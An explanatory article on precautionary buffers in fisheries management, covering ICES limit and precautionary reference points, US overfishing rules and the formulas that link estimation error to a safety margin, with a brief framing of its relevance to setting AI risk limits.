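# Precautionary buffers in fisheries management and their use for AI risk limits

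## How fish stocks are measured, and why a limit needs a second, safer line

Fisheries managers decide how much fish boats may catch each year without knowing how many fish there are. Since the 1990s, many have used a precautionary buffer. Scientists estimate a limit, the stock size or fishing rate at which serious harm begins, and managers hold the fishery to a safer value. The gap between the two is wider when the estimate is less certain. In one of the two most developed versions, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fish stocks in the north-east Atlantic, sets a second reference point on the safe side of the limit. In the other, the regional councils that manage US fisheries lower the permitted catch by an amount based on a chosen probability of overfishing, called P-star.

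The fisheries approach interests people who set risk limits for AI because estimates of AI risk are uncertain too. Setting a limit without a margin means treating the estimate as exact.

### An invented stock

Fisheries managers count fish by stock. NOAA Fisheries (2023), the US federal fisheries agency, defines a biological stock as a group of individuals of one species that live in the same region and interbreed when mature. Managers usually work with the same group, though they sometimes split it at a political border or treat several species as one stock.

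An imaginary stock of flatfish in a large bay had a spawning biomass (the total weight of mature fish) of 200,000 tonnes before anyone fished it. To keep the sums easy, every fish counts as mature. The number of young fish that join the stock each year is called recruitment. It is 50 million in an ordinary year and anywhere from 20 to 100 million in others, mostly because of the weather. When spawning biomass is below about 40,000 tonnes, there are too few parents, and recruitment drops regardless of the weather.

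The bay can support a fishery because its stock grows when fishing thins it out. At 200,000 tonnes the fish compete for food and the stock only replaces its losses. Left alone, it would grow by 15,000 tonnes a year at 150,000 tonnes, by 20,000 at 100,000 tonnes, and by 15,000 again at 50,000 tonnes, since a small stock has fewer fish to grow and reproduce. If boats catch exactly this growth, the stock stays the same size. The peak, 20,000 tonnes a year, is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest average catch that boats can take indefinitely under given conditions. Conditions change, and ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) treats reference points based on maximum sustainable yield as valid for only about five to ten years.

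Fishing mortality is the rate at which fishing removes fish. Taking 20,000 tonnes a year from a stock of 100,000 tonnes is a rate of 0.20. The figures for the bay are plain fractions like this one, which ICES also uses for Icelandic cod. ICES mostly uses an instantaneous rate, though, and on that scale 0.20 means removing about 18 per cent of the fish in a year. Of the quantities in this account, managers directly control only fishing mortality. They influence the size of the stock through it, but in any one year natural variation can affect stock size more than fishing does.

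Scientists can't count every fish in a stock, so they use a statistical model, called a stock assessment, to estimate the stock's size and the rate at which boats are fishing it. According to NOAA's *State of the Science–Stock Assessments* (2025), the model uses three kinds of data: abundance, mostly from research surveys; biology, such as growth and natural deaths; and catch. US scientists complete about 200 assessments a year for more than 500 managed stocks, so many stocks go years without a new one. Even a new assessment is partly a forecast. In an ICES example, scientists working in 2020 with data up to 2019 project the stock's size at the start of 2021, the year their advice covers.

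A control rule, which is a formula agreed beforehand, then converts the estimate into a catch limit. In the bay, boats may take 16 per cent of the stock when the estimate is 80,000 tonnes or more. Below 80,000 tonnes the percentage falls in proportion to the estimate, and below 40,000 fishing stops. An estimate of 120,000 tonnes therefore gives a catch limit of 19,200 tonnes, while an estimate of 60,000 tonnes gives a rate of 12 per cent and a limit of 7,200 tonnes.

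### What goes wrong at the limit

Managers see only an estimate of the stock, never its true size. It would be simpler to fish at the full rate until the estimate falls to 40,000 tonnes, where the harm begins, and then stop. But the true stock could already be below 40,000 tonnes by then.

Suppose the assessment is right on average but has an ordinary amount of error, with a standard deviation (which fisheries scientists write as sigma) of 0.3 on a logarithmic scale. Then if the estimate is 40,000 tonnes, the true figure will be between roughly 30,000 and 54,000 tonnes about two times in three. If managers wait for the estimate to fall to a limit of 40,000 tonnes, the stock will already be below the limit about half the time, and below 30,000 tonnes about one time in six. If assessments tend to overestimate the stock, it will be below the limit more than half the time.

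Acting earlier improves the odds, and by how much depends on the error.

| Estimated spawning biomass | Chance that the true value is below 40,000 t, sigma 0.3 | Same chance, sigma 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 t | 50% | 50% |
| 50,000 t | 23% | 7% |
| 60,000 t | 9% | 0.3% |
| 65,500 t | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 80,000 t | 1% | under 0.1% |

No row reaches zero risk, so managers have to choose how much risk to tolerate, and biology alone can't settle that choice. If they accept a 5 per cent chance, they must treat 65,500 tonnes as their danger line. If a better survey halved the error, the line could fall to 51,200 tonnes, and boats could fish normally at stock sizes that now call for caution.

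Delay adds to the risk of crossing the limit. Garcia (1996), in *The Precautionary Approach to Fisheries and Its Implications for Fishery Research, Technology and Management*, pointed out that fishing fleets are very slow to change, for financial, cultural and technical reasons, and that long-lived fish recover slowly. A fishery that starts cutting back only when it reaches the limit may therefore cross it, even when the estimate was right.

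### Limit, precautionary point, target and trigger

People often use these four words as if they meant the same thing. In the bay they are four different numbers.

The limit is the point at which serious harm begins. Here it is 40,000 tonnes, the stock size below which recruitment starts to fail. Because the limit depends on the biology of the fish, better surveys would change it only if scientists learned something new about recruitment from them.

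The precautionary point, here 65,500 tonnes, is the limit moved to the safe side to allow for error. How far it is moved depends on the quality of the assessment and the risk that managers accept, not on any change in the fish at that level.

The target is where managers want the fishery to be. In the bay, that is a fishing rate of 0.16, at which the stock settles at around 120,000 tonnes. Rosenberg and Restrepo explain in *Precautionary Management Reference Points and Management Strategies* that a fishery will fluctuate around its target, and small misses are cause for alarm only if they keep falling on the same side, but crossing a limit even once may call for immediate cuts in fishing.

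The trigger is a measured value at which an action agreed beforehand must start. The bay's managers begin to reduce the fishing rate when the stock falls to 80,000 tonnes, well before it is in danger. Garcia compared such points to the alarms on a large tanker, which the crew sets to go off when the water under the keel gets too shallow.

Fisheries advice often uses one number as both the precautionary point and the trigger, which is a big reason people confuse them. For one stock of blue ling, a deep-water fish, ICES sets the biomass limit at 54,000 tonnes and both the precautionary point and the trigger at 75,037 tonnes. A precautionary point allows for error in the estimate, while the ICES trigger should mark the bottom of the range in which a well-managed stock normally fluctuates. Finding that range takes years of observing the stock under the right fishing rate, and when ICES lacks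 those observations, it normally uses the precautionary point as the trigger. The blue ling stock was well above both in 2025, at 98,695 tonnes. Boats would have had to catch 50,413 tonnes that year, four and a half times what ICES advised, to bring the stock down to its limit.

Early-warning points are most useful when data are scarce or the stock is erratic, but they may stop working in those same conditions. Garcia called this paradoxical. If sigma in the bay were 0.6, the precautionary point for a 5 per cent risk would be about 107,000 tonnes, which is above the trigger and not far below the 120,000 tonnes at which managers hope to keep the stock. Managers could not then reliably tell from any assessment which side of the lines the stock was on.

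### Where the idea came from

For decades managers aimed for maximum sustainable yield. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea made it the international standard, although scientists had argued since the 1960s that a stock fished that hard could already be unstable. In 1992 the Rio Declaration on the environment committed states to a precautionary approach, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage.

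The United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement (1995) turned this into rules for fish that cross or migrate beyond national waters. Under Article 6, states must be "more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate". They must also set reference points for each stock and decide in advance what they will do if a stock passes one. IISD, an institute that reports on environmental negotiations, traces Annex II to a working group of spring 1994 and to technical papers from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The annex's two most relevant standards are that the risk of passing a limit must be "very low" and that targets need only hold on average. (The annex uses "precautionary reference point" for both limits and targets; ICES uses the narrower sense above.) Where data are poor, states must set provisional points, if necessary by analogy with better-known stocks, and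 monitor the fishery more closely until they can revise them.

Annex II also makes the fishing rate that produces maximum sustainable yield a minimum standard for limits. Thompson and Mace (1997), in *The Evolution of Precautionary Approaches to Fisheries Management*, called this a "profound and significant departure" from normal practice, in which managers aimed at that rate and often overshot it. Together with the demand for a very low risk, this standard implies fishing well below that rate. Practice has changed only partly. ICES still advises fishing at the maximum-yield rate when a stock is above its trigger, provided the long-term chance of falling below the biomass limit does not exceed 5 per cent, though an ICES workshop has since looked into a lower target.

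Guidance from FAO (1996), which experts drafted at a meeting in Lysekil, Sweden, in June 1995, covers how to apply such rules. In one example, a fishery must keep its spawning biomass above 30 per cent of the unfished level with high probability. If the target fishing rate would bring the stock down to 35 per cent, the target may be too close to the limit, and managers must change the target. Under the guidance, managers should also start deciding what to do before a stock is about to cross a limit. Fishing does not require proof that it is harmless, since all fishing has some effect, and the standard of proof should match the potential risk while taking account of the expected benefits. According to Thompson and Mace, the tone is moderate because most mistakes in fisheries are probably reversible, so managers were reluctant to adopt the stricter precautionary principle, which had led to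 outright bans in some cases.

None of these texts put a number on "very low". In 1996 the fisheries scientists Caddy and McGarvey proposed that managers choose one. Managers would fix the limit and the probability of passing it that they were prepared to accept. Scientists would supply the uncertainty of the estimated fishing rate, as a coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The target then follows by calculation. If the errors follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, it is

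target rate = limit rate ÷ (1 + z × CV)

where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves the accepted probability in the upper tail: 0.84 for 20 per cent, 1.28 for 10 per cent and 1.64 for 5 per cent. In the bay the limit rate, by the UN standard, is 0.20. With a CV of 0.3 the three targets come to 0.160, 0.144 and 0.134, and the bay's managers have evidently settled for the 20 per cent risk.

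The managers' caution reduces the long-run catch proportionally less than it reduces the fishing rate, because the lower rate applies to a larger stock. The bay yields 19,200 tonnes a year at a rate of 0.160 and about 17,800 at 0.134, against a maximum of 20,000 at 0.20. But the stock needs time to grow. If it stands at 100,000 tonnes when the managers cut the rate from 0.20 to 0.160, the first year's catch falls by a fifth, from 20,000 tonnes to 16,000, and this is the loss fishers notice. Garcia thought that attention to such short-term losses explained why managers had so seldom applied precautionary measures that scientists had recommended for years.

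The target can also depend on the assumed error curve. For accepted probabilities between 10 and 30 per cent, Caddy and McGarvey got similar targets from a normal curve and a lognormal one, which has a longer upper tail, but at 5 per cent the targets diverged. Stricter managers therefore rely more on an assumption about rare, large errors, for which they have the least data.

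## Where the limit is set

A buffer is a distance from a limit, so someone has to set the limit first. The managers of the invented bay know that recruitment starts to fail below 40,000 tonnes because that figure is part of the example. Scientists who assess a real stock have to look for the threshold in past data, which often don't show it.

ICES's *Report of the Study Group on the Further Development of the Precautionary Approach* (2003) defines Blim, the limit for spawning biomass, as the biomass below which recruitment becomes impaired "or the dynamics of the stock are ...". Blim may therefore be a stock size below which scientists have seen recruitment fail, or simply the smallest stock size they have observed.

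### Finding the breakpoint

Scientists begin with a scatter plot in which each dot is one year. Its position along the bottom is the spawning biomass, and its height is the recruitment that followed. Both numbers come from the stock assessment, so both contain error. The scientists then fit a line with a single bend, a method called segmented regression. If S* is the biomass at the bend, the line is

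recruitment = a × biomass, when biomass is below S*

recruitment = a × S*, when biomass is S* or more

Recruitment is constant when the stock is above the bend, and falls in a straight line towards zero as the stock shrinks below it. Scientists choose the values of a and S* that best fit the dots, and S* becomes the candidate for Blim. In the bay, S* is 40,000 tonnes and a is 1,250 recruits per tonne. That gives 50 million recruits at any stock size above the bend and 25 million at 20,000 tonnes.

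The weather makes the bend hard to see. In good weather, a stock of 20,000 tonnes could produce 50 million recruits, as many as a healthy stock produces in an ordinary year. Scientists therefore need many years of data on both sides of the bend, and they have data from below it only if the stock has already been dangerously small. In 2002, an ICES group looked at the plots for 66 stocks and saw a possible bend in only 25.

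Even when there is a bend, its position depends on the method used to find it. *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF1)* (Albertsen, Bartolino and colleagues, 2022) describes tests on small open-water fish in which the choice of method influenced Blim more than any other factor. The report of a follow-up meeting, *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF2)* (Lordan, Orio and colleagues, 2022), discusses an extreme case, the herring west of Scotland. Segmented regression puts this stock's limit at 430,770 tonnes. Two other methods, based on low stock sizes that still produced good recruitment, put it at 107,000 and 46,600 tonnes, depending on what counts as good. The highest estimate is about nine times the lowest because recruitment in this stock keeps rising with stock size without levelling off, so the data have no clear bend. About a third of the stocks in one analysis had this pattern.

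Scientists also have to decide which years of data to use. For some stocks, including North Sea cod and herring, they have dropped older years because they think the sea has become more or less productive since. If this lowers the limit when a stock is doing badly, it permits more fishing just then. Jake Rice, a Canadian participant in ICES's 2002 meeting, simulated limits that moved with productivity. Boats gained a one-off catch when the limit fell. But the stock stayed stuck at its lower level when conditions improved, and the boats lost far more catch than they had gained, even over a single productivity cycle.

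### When no breakpoint shows

If there is no visible bend, ICES often falls back on Bloss, the lowest spawning biomass in the assessment's record. How it uses Bloss depends on the pattern in the scatter. ICES had four categories of pattern in 2003 and now has six stock types, which are roughly as follows.

| Pattern in the scatter | What ICES does |
|---|---|
| Recruitment falls below a visible bend | Uses the bend as the limit |
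| Mostly weak years, with an occasional very large one | Uses the lowest biomass that produced good recruitment as the limit |
| Recruitment keeps rising with biomass | Sets a limit, but its value depends heavily on the method |
| Recruitment rises as biomass falls | Uses Bloss as the precautionary point |
| Biomass has varied widely, with no sign of harm | Uses Bloss as the limit |
| Biomass has varied little, with no sign of harm | Uses Bloss as the precautionary point |

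Bloss has two roles here because a record low means different things in different stocks. If boats have fished a stock heavily and it has been both large and small, no one knows what would happen below its lowest recorded size, so letting it fall further would be risky. If boats have fished a stock only lightly, its lowest recorded size was probably still safe, and harm should begin somewhere below that.

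Whether Bloss is used as the limit or as the precautionary point matters as much as the buffer itself. ICES commonly sets the precautionary point at 1.4 times the limit. If a stock has a Bloss of 50,000 tonnes and that is used as the limit, the precautionary point is 70,000 tonnes. If Bloss is instead used as the precautionary point for the same stock, with the same data, the limit drops to about 36,000 tonnes, and managers can let the stock fall to 50,000 tonnes before it counts as being in danger.

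The boundary between "varied widely" and "varied little" is also a matter of judgement. Albertsen and colleagues found stocks with similar variation on opposite sides of it, and *An empirical review of ICES reference points* (Silvar-Viladomiu, Batts and colleagues, 2022) called for numerical criteria. Participants at the 2002 meeting similarly worried that some of ICES's original precautionary points should have been limits, which would mean that managers of those stocks lacked the buffer they thought they had.

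Bloss is also the most common basis for Blim. Lordan and colleagues report that, of 79 stocks with full assessments, ICES had set Blim at Bloss for 32 and derived it from Bloss for another 10. Albertsen and colleagues objected that Bloss has "no biological underpinning" and simply reflects how hard people have fished. Suppose boats in the bay had once fished the stock down to 30,000 tonnes during a run of good weather. The scatter might show no harm, and the limit would be 30,000 tonnes, well below the point where recruitment starts to fail. If instead the stock had never fallen below 90,000 tonnes and scientists set the limit there, managers would treat a stock near its most productive size as if it were close to collapse.

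The lack of a bend in the plot of recruitment against spawning biomass might also mean that recruitment does not fall until the stock is almost gone. Gilbert (1997) pointed out that most fish lay so many eggs that recruitment could be unrelated to spawning biomass down to a level barely distinguishable from zero. On the plot, such a stock would look the same as one that had never been small enough for recruitment to fall.

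### A fraction of the unfished stock

Several other fishery bodies avoid the problem by setting the limit as a percentage of B0, the spawning biomass the stock would have without fishing. The commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific uses 20 per cent. New Zealand requires a rebuilding plan when a stock falls below 20 per cent of B0 or half the biomass that gives maximum sustainable yield, whichever is higher. It considers closing the fishery below a second, lower limit of at least 10 per cent of B0.

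Albertsen and colleagues compared ICES's limits with this standard. They estimated B0 for 69 stocks by simulating each one for 200 years without fishing. Blim ranged from 1.3 to 38 per cent of B0, and half of the values were below 10 per cent. Their method tends to underestimate B0, so the true percentages may be smaller.

One proposal was for ICES to set Blim at a bend in the stock-recruitment curve only where the data clearly show one, and otherwise at 10 to 25 per cent of B0 (unfished biomass), depending on the biology of the stock. Stocks with rare, very large year classes (fish born in the same year) would keep their own rule. In an accompanying simulation of 68 stocks, ICES's existing rule was the least robust of those tested. The proposal's supporters didn't claim much precision for the percentages, and called a floor of 10 per cent a "least bad" choice.

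The follow-up workshop in January 2022 did not agree to the change, which would have based the limits for about two thirds of the stocks on B0. Participants doubted that anyone could estimate B0 well in waters fished for so long. New Zealand's fisheries are recent enough for scientists to have a plausible idea of the unfished stock, but the unfished stock of North Sea cod is hard to know. B0 also changes when fish grow more slowly or die younger, even if the relation between parents and recruits stays the same.

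Participants also doubted that any single percentage would work. Where stocks had both kinds of limit, 10 per cent of B0 was unrelated to the limit from recruitment data, and for some stocks it was far above sizes that had apparently produced plenty of young fish. For others it may be too low. In an analysis of about 80 stocks, only 32 per cent reached three-quarters of their maximum recruitment at a fifth of the largest biomass on record, a level that Lordan and colleagues took as roughly equivalent to 10 per cent of B0 for some stocks. A limit at that level would come after recruitment had dropped in most of the stocks analysed.

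The Allee effect is a reason to worry about low limits in particular. Normally a stock's percentage growth rate rises as the stock shrinks. The bay's stock grows by 10 per cent a year at 150,000 tonnes and by 30 per cent at 50,000. With an Allee effect, the rate instead falls as the stock shrinks below some threshold. Fish may struggle to find mates, or predators may take a larger share of them, and the stock may recover slowly or not at all even if fishing stops.

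The evidence for an Allee effect is mixed. Lordan and colleagues cite recent work that found one in four of nine herring stocks in the north-east Atlantic, and in cod off southern Newfoundland. The cod threshold was 44 to 46 per cent of the largest biomass on record. Assuming that record was about half of B0, the threshold is 20 to 25 per cent of B0. But *The dynamics of fish populations at low abundance and prospects for rebuilding and recovery* (Hilborn, Hively and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier test on a large collection of stocks, in which no more showed the effect than would be expected by chance. Keith and Hutchings (2012) found a range of patterns across 207 stocks. Tests like these, which count recruits per spawner, can miss an Allee effect caused by older fish dying at a higher rate.

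If the cod figure applied widely, the usual buffer would not be enough. With the limit at 10 per cent of B0, a precautionary point at 1.4 times the limit would be 14 per cent, which is still inside the range where recovery is in doubt. One cod stock and a guess about its unfished size are not enough to show that the figure applies widely, and the workshop asked for more research. It did recommend letting scientists use a fraction of B0 as the limit where the assessment model itself estimates the relation between parents and recruits. ICES already did this for spurdog, a small shark.

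A third workshop, ICES's WKNEWREF (2024), calculated reference points for more than 20 stocks and settled on a compromise. It recommended using numerical criteria to sort stocks into types, and replacing Bloss with an "empirical" limit for stocks that have varied widely without showing harm. It also recommended that scientists always calculate what percentage of B0 a limit represents, as a check, and said they could use a percentage of B0 as the limit itself if the usual methods gave an unreasonable answer. It advised that Blim always be above the Allee threshold, if one exists and can be estimated.

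It is unclear whether ICES has since adopted any of this. Its guideline on these reference points, ICES (2021), predates all three reports, and a second version followed in June 2022. ICES's current list, *Technical guidelines*, includes the guideline but gives no date for it. According to *MIRIA Statement 2026* (2026) from PelAC, a stakeholder council for open-water fisheries, ICES has changed its rules for catch advice on stocks already below Blim, but those rules don't cover where Blim is set.

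### Two separate tests in US law

US managers assess separately whether the fishing rate is too high and whether the stock is too small. Richard Methot of NOAA described the system for Albertsen and colleagues. Overfishing means fishing above a maximum rate, usually the one that gives maximum sustainable yield or a more easily estimated substitute. Applying that rate to the current stock gives the overfishing limit, a catch in tonnes. A stock is overfished if it is below a minimum size, typically half the biomass that gives maximum sustainable yield. Managers must then adopt a rebuilding plan, normally with a ten-year deadline.

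In the bay, the maximum fishing rate would be 0.20 and the minimum stock size 50,000 tonnes. If the stock were 45,000 tonnes and no boats were fishing it, it would be overfished, but no overfishing would be taking place. At 60,000 tonnes, the stock would grow by 16,800 tonnes a year, so it would still grow if boats took 13,200 tonnes, a rate of 0.22. Under US law, that would be overfishing, even though the stock is not overfished. Methot admits that the terms are confusing, but the rate test can detect a problem before the stock has shrunk.

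ICES also has a rate limit, Flim, but defines it as the rate that would, on average, bring the stock down to Blim. In the bay that is 0.32, far above the US maximum. ICES's advice starts from the maximum-yield rate, so it doesn't advise fishing that hard, but Flim marks a much later stage of trouble than the US limit does. The US minimum size, half the maximum-yield biomass, is a convention that doesn't depend on anyone having seen recruitment fail. It is usually stricter than ICES's limits, whose median is 39 per cent of the maximum-yield biomass.

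### What a buffer inherits from its limit

ICES's buffer allows for error in the stock estimate but not in Blim. A good assessment can therefore produce a narrow buffer around a very uncertain limit. For the herring west of Scotland, adding the usual buffer to the lowest of the three limits gives a precautionary point of about 65,000 tonnes, well below the next lowest limit of 107,000 tonnes. In 2002, the ICES study group rejected an earlier proposal to use the uncertainty of the bend instead, with the low end of its range as the limit and the high end as the precautionary point.

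The basis of the limit also changes what a 5 per cent risk of crossing it means. If scientists have found a clear bend, it is roughly the risk that there are too few parents. If the limit is Bloss, it is the risk that the stock is smaller than anyone has seen it, and the chance of harm could be much higher or lower than 5 per cent. If the limit is a percentage of B0, it is the risk of crossing a limit based mostly on experience with other stocks, so it matters how similar those stocks are. Better surveys would narrow the buffer in all of these cases, but they wouldn't show what happens below Bloss as long as managers keep the stock above it.

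## The ICES precautionary point and the size of its buffer

An ICES study group calculated the first precautionary points in 1998 for as many stocks as it could. Bpa is a spawning biomass somewhat above the limit Blim, and Fpa is a fishing rate somewhat below the limit Flim. ICES counted a stock as inside safe biological limits if its estimated biomass was above Bpa and its estimated fishing rate was below Fpa. If either estimate reached its precautionary point, ICES advised less fishing.

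EU fisheries law uses the phrase "safe biological limits" too. ClientEarth's *Linking the law to biological reference points used in scientific advice* (2020), a briefing from an environmental law charity, cites the definition, which requires a "high probability" that the stock is above Blim and the fishing rate below Flim but doesn't specify how high. ICES described its precautionary points in similarly loose terms, but its formula uses a 5 per cent chance of being past the limit. The same figure is now in the EU's plan for the Baltic, which the environmental group FishSec (2025) cites as a legal safeguard.

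### Deriving the formula

The formula assumes that errors multiply the true stock size. An assessment is as likely to give 1.3 times the true figure as to give the true figure divided by 1.3. This suits fish stocks, since biomass can't be negative and errors in tonnes tend to be larger for larger stocks. If the logarithms of these errors follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, the error is called lognormal, and sigma is the standard deviation of that curve:

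ln(estimate) = ln(true biomass) + error

Suppose the estimate is exactly Bpa. The true biomass is then below Blim only if the error is greater than ln(Bpa) − ln(Blim), which is the same as ln(Bpa ÷ Blim). On a normal curve, 5 per cent of errors are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. The chance is therefore 5 per cent when

ln(Bpa ÷ Blim) = 1.645 × sigma

and undoing the logarithm gives

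Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645 × sigma)

Only one end of the curve matters for a limit, because a stock that is larger than estimated is in no danger. The multiplier here is therefore smaller than the familiar 1.96, which leaves 2.5 per cent at each end.

For fishing mortality, the danger is that the true rate is higher than the estimate, so the sign changes:

Fpa = Flim × exp(−1.645 × sigma)

Here sigma is the error in the estimated fishing rate, which can differ from the error in biomass.

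The table applies both formulas to a stock with a Blim of 100,000 tonnes and the bay's Flim of 0.32. The last column keeps the precautionary point at 139,000 tonnes, the correct value for a sigma of 0.2, and shows the actual risk at that point for other values of sigma.

| Sigma | Bpa | Fpa | Chance that the stock is below Blim when the estimate is 139,000 t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 118,000 t | 0.27 | under 0.1% |
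| 0.2 | 139,000 t | 0.23 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 164,000 t | 0.20 | 14% |
| 0.4 | 193,000 t | 0.17 | 21% |

Managers who assume 0.2 when the error is really 0.3 therefore run nearly three times the risk they intended.

The 5 per cent risk is a convention. At a sigma of 0.2, accepting a 10 per cent risk would lower Bpa from 139,000 to 129,000 tonnes, and accepting only 1 per cent would raise it to 159,000. Raising sigma from 0.2 to 0.3 would change Bpa more than either, so the choice of sigma can matter more than the choice of risk.

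Strictly, the derivation gives the chance that scientists would estimate a stock at Bpa or higher if it were really at Blim. Treating this as the chance that a stock estimated at Bpa is really below Blim assumes that scientists had no other reason to expect one stock size over another. Suppose heavy fishing leads the bay's scientists to expect about 40,000 tonnes before they see a new, independent estimate, and both the expectation and the estimate have a sigma of 0.3. If the estimate is 65,500 tonnes, the bay's precautionary point, the chance that the stock is below its limit is about 12 per cent. If they had expected 120,000 tonnes, the chance would be far below 1 per cent. Assessment models already account for some of this prior information by using data from earlier years, but the standard buffer is still most likely to be too small for a stock that scientists have other reasons to worry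 about.

### Where sigma comes from

Someone has to supply sigma. An ICES study group on risk reported in 2008 that scientists usually chose it by expert judgement.

The precautionary point for blue ling in ICES's advice, 75,037 tonnes, looks precise only because it is the limit of 54,000 tonnes multiplied by exp(1.645 × 0.2). For beaked redfish, a deep-water fish of the north-east Arctic, the Institute of Marine Research's *Beaked redfish in ICES subareas 1 and 2 (Northeast Arctic)* gives a limit of 227,000 tonnes and a precautionary point of 315,000, also with a sigma of 0.2. Two such different assessments are unlikely to have exactly the same error, so this sigma was probably not estimated separately for each stock. ICES (2022) uses a less round sigma, 0.246, for blue whiting, which puts the precautionary point at 2.25 million tonnes, one and a half times the limit.

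The common rule of thumb, Bpa = 1.4 × Blim, is the same formula with sigma set to about 0.2, so anyone who uses it is assuming that the assessment is that accurate. A fixed multiplier is simple, and it stops scientists from arguing for a small sigma to allow a larger catch. But it also removes the main attraction of a buffer based on uncertainty, which is that a fishery benefits from better surveys and is penalized when its data get worse.

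The 2008 group also described a method that relies less on judgement. Scientists compare each past assessment's estimate with a later estimate for the same year, then choose a cutoff that the ratio of the two rarely exceeds. Suppose the bay has such pairs for 20 years, and the original estimate was more than 1.5 times the later one in only one year. With a cutoff of 1.5, Bpa would be 1.5 times Blim, or 60,000 tonnes.

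This method doesn't assume the errors follow a bell-shaped curve, and it captures any tendency to overestimate the stock, which the formula treats as zero. However, 20 years give only one observation in the worst 5 per cent, so a single bad year can move the line a long way. The later estimates can also be wrong. If scientists have always assumed too low a rate of natural death, the old and new estimates share the mistake and the ratios don't show it.

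ICES's 2002 study group looked at a similar comparison for Fpa, between the fishing rate managers had intended and the rate boats actually reached. Boats can exceed the intended rate because the stock estimate was too high or because they caught more than managers allowed. The comparison covers both causes, while a sigma for assessment error alone leaves out the second.

### Running the formula backwards

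For some stocks there was no limit to start from. Scientists instead adopted Bloss, the lowest spawning biomass on record, as Bpa, and sometimes ran the formula backwards to get a limit:

Blim = Bpa × exp(−1.645 × sigma)

ICES uses this calculation to set lower limits for stocks that show no sign of harm at their lowest recorded size. Suppose Bloss is 100,000 tonnes and serves as Bpa. The limit is 72,000 tonnes with a sigma of 0.2 and 52,000 tonnes with a sigma of 0.4. The gap between Bpa and the limit is rightly wider when the assessment is worse, but it widens because the limit drops. Managers start to act at 100,000 tonnes in either case, and, oddly, the stock with the worse assessment has to fall further before ICES counts it as past its limit.

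The limit for such a stock is probably somewhere below Bloss. The backwards formula uses sigma to set how far below, but sigma measures only how well scientists can estimate the stock today, not how far it could fall below Bloss before recruitment started to fail.

### Were the buffers wide enough?

Bertelsen and Sparholt (2002) examined ICES's advice for 33 stocks and found that the buffers allowed for less uncertainty than the catch forecasts contained. The two amounts should be at least roughly comparable, since managers use a forecast to set next year's catch. The forecast starts from the assessment, including its error, and adds assumptions about this year's catch, fish growth and the number of young fish joining the stock. A sigma that covers only the assessment omits the uncertainty in those assumptions.

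For example, if the assessment has a sigma of 0.2 and the forecast adds an independent error of the same size, the combined sigma is 0.28 (the square root of 0.2² + 0.2²). The multiplier should be 1.59 instead of 1.39. If ICES keeps 1.39, a stock forecast to be at Bpa has a 12 per cent chance of being below its limit.

Changes to the assessment model are another source of error that sigma may miss. A new model can revise the estimates for a stock's whole history, while a Bpa in tonnes stays at the value set using the old model. If a new model raised every estimate for the bay by 20 per cent, an estimate of 60,000 tonnes would become 72,000, and the stock would appear to have passed its precautionary point of 65,500 tonnes even though it had not grown. ICES scientists encountered this problem with hake in 2002 and considered expressing the stock relative to its size in a chosen year, so that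 the reference point would move with the estimates.

Hauge and colleagues (2007) raised a different objection, that ICES's definitions were unclear. The history of the first precautionary points supports this. Before 1998, ICES had set a "minimum biologically acceptable level" for a number of stocks. For some, this was the stock size below which poor recruitment became more likely, which makes it a limit. For others, it was the size at which scientists became concerned, and ICES carried it over as Bpa. A reader who saw only the numbers couldn't tell whether a given Bpa had a calculated limit beneath it or was an older warning level.

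It was also unclear how managers should use the points. ICES stressed that they marked the edge of the safe area and were "not targets", yet the 2002 group was looking for ways to move stocks out of cycles of fluctuation around Bpa. A stock that managers steer towards Bpa will be below it about half the time. Even if the estimate is exactly at Bpa every year, the stock will on average be below its limit one year in twenty. ClientEarth later made much the same complaint about EU ministers' use of the points, arguing that a catch set to reach Fpa or Bpa only keeps a stock from collapsing, whereas the aim under EU law is stocks large enough to give the maximum sustainable yield.

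Froese (2014) argued that when ICES took the lowest spawning biomass that still produced some recruitment as the limit and multiplied it by 1.4, the precautionary point was often "unrealistically low" and so failed to make impaired recruitment unlikely. This criticism is mostly about the limit, and the buffer doesn't cover error in the limit. If recruitment starts to fail at 100,000 tonnes but ICES has set the limit at 60,000, the rule of thumb gives a Bpa of 84,000 tonnes, and a declining stock will have impaired recruitment before it reaches Bpa.

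Together, these criticisms make it hard to accept 5 per cent as the real risk at Bpa. Bertelsen and Sparholt's result is the most directly relevant, because it concerns the quantity that sigma is meant to measure. The buffers could still be useful, since one based on a sigma of 0.2 cuts the risk from 50 per cent to 14 per cent if the true sigma is 0.3, as the table above shows.

### From a margin of error to a simulated risk

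The original Fpa formula also had no term for fluctuations in the stock. Fpa was the estimated fishing rate at which there was a 5 per cent chance that the true rate was above Flim, the rate that brings a stock down to Blim on average. A stock fished at exactly Fpa can still fall below Blim after a run of poor recruitment.

At the December 2002 meeting, Lassen, O'Brien and Sparholt proposed setting Fpa by simulation instead. Scientists would simulate the stock far into the future, with the uncertainties included, and set Fpa at the fishing rate that kept spawning biomass above Blim with an agreed probability. They also proposed redefining Bpa as the spawning biomass that a stock fished at Fpa would fall below a quarter of the time. Bpa would then have depended on how much the stock naturally varies as well as on how well scientists can measure it.

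ICES eventually adopted the first idea. By November 2021, Albertsen and colleagues could define Fpa as the "same as" FP.05, the fishing rate at which spawning biomass has, over the long run, at most a 5 per cent chance of falling below Blim. Advice for individual stocks cites a 2021 ICES document for the change. Bpa kept its old formula, so the two precautionary points no longer have the same basis.

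Albertsen and colleagues describe a standard version of the simulation, designed to match ICES's most common settings. It draws each year's recruitment at random around a fitted stock-recruitment line, and draws the fish's weight, age at maturity and natural death rate from recent years. It also adds an error to the fishing rate, with a default size of 0.212. Part of each year's error carries over into the next, because an assessment that is too optimistic one year is often too optimistic the year after. The simulation runs for 200 years, and scientists keep the last 50. FP.05 is the highest fishing rate at which the stock is below Blim no more than 5 per cent of the time.

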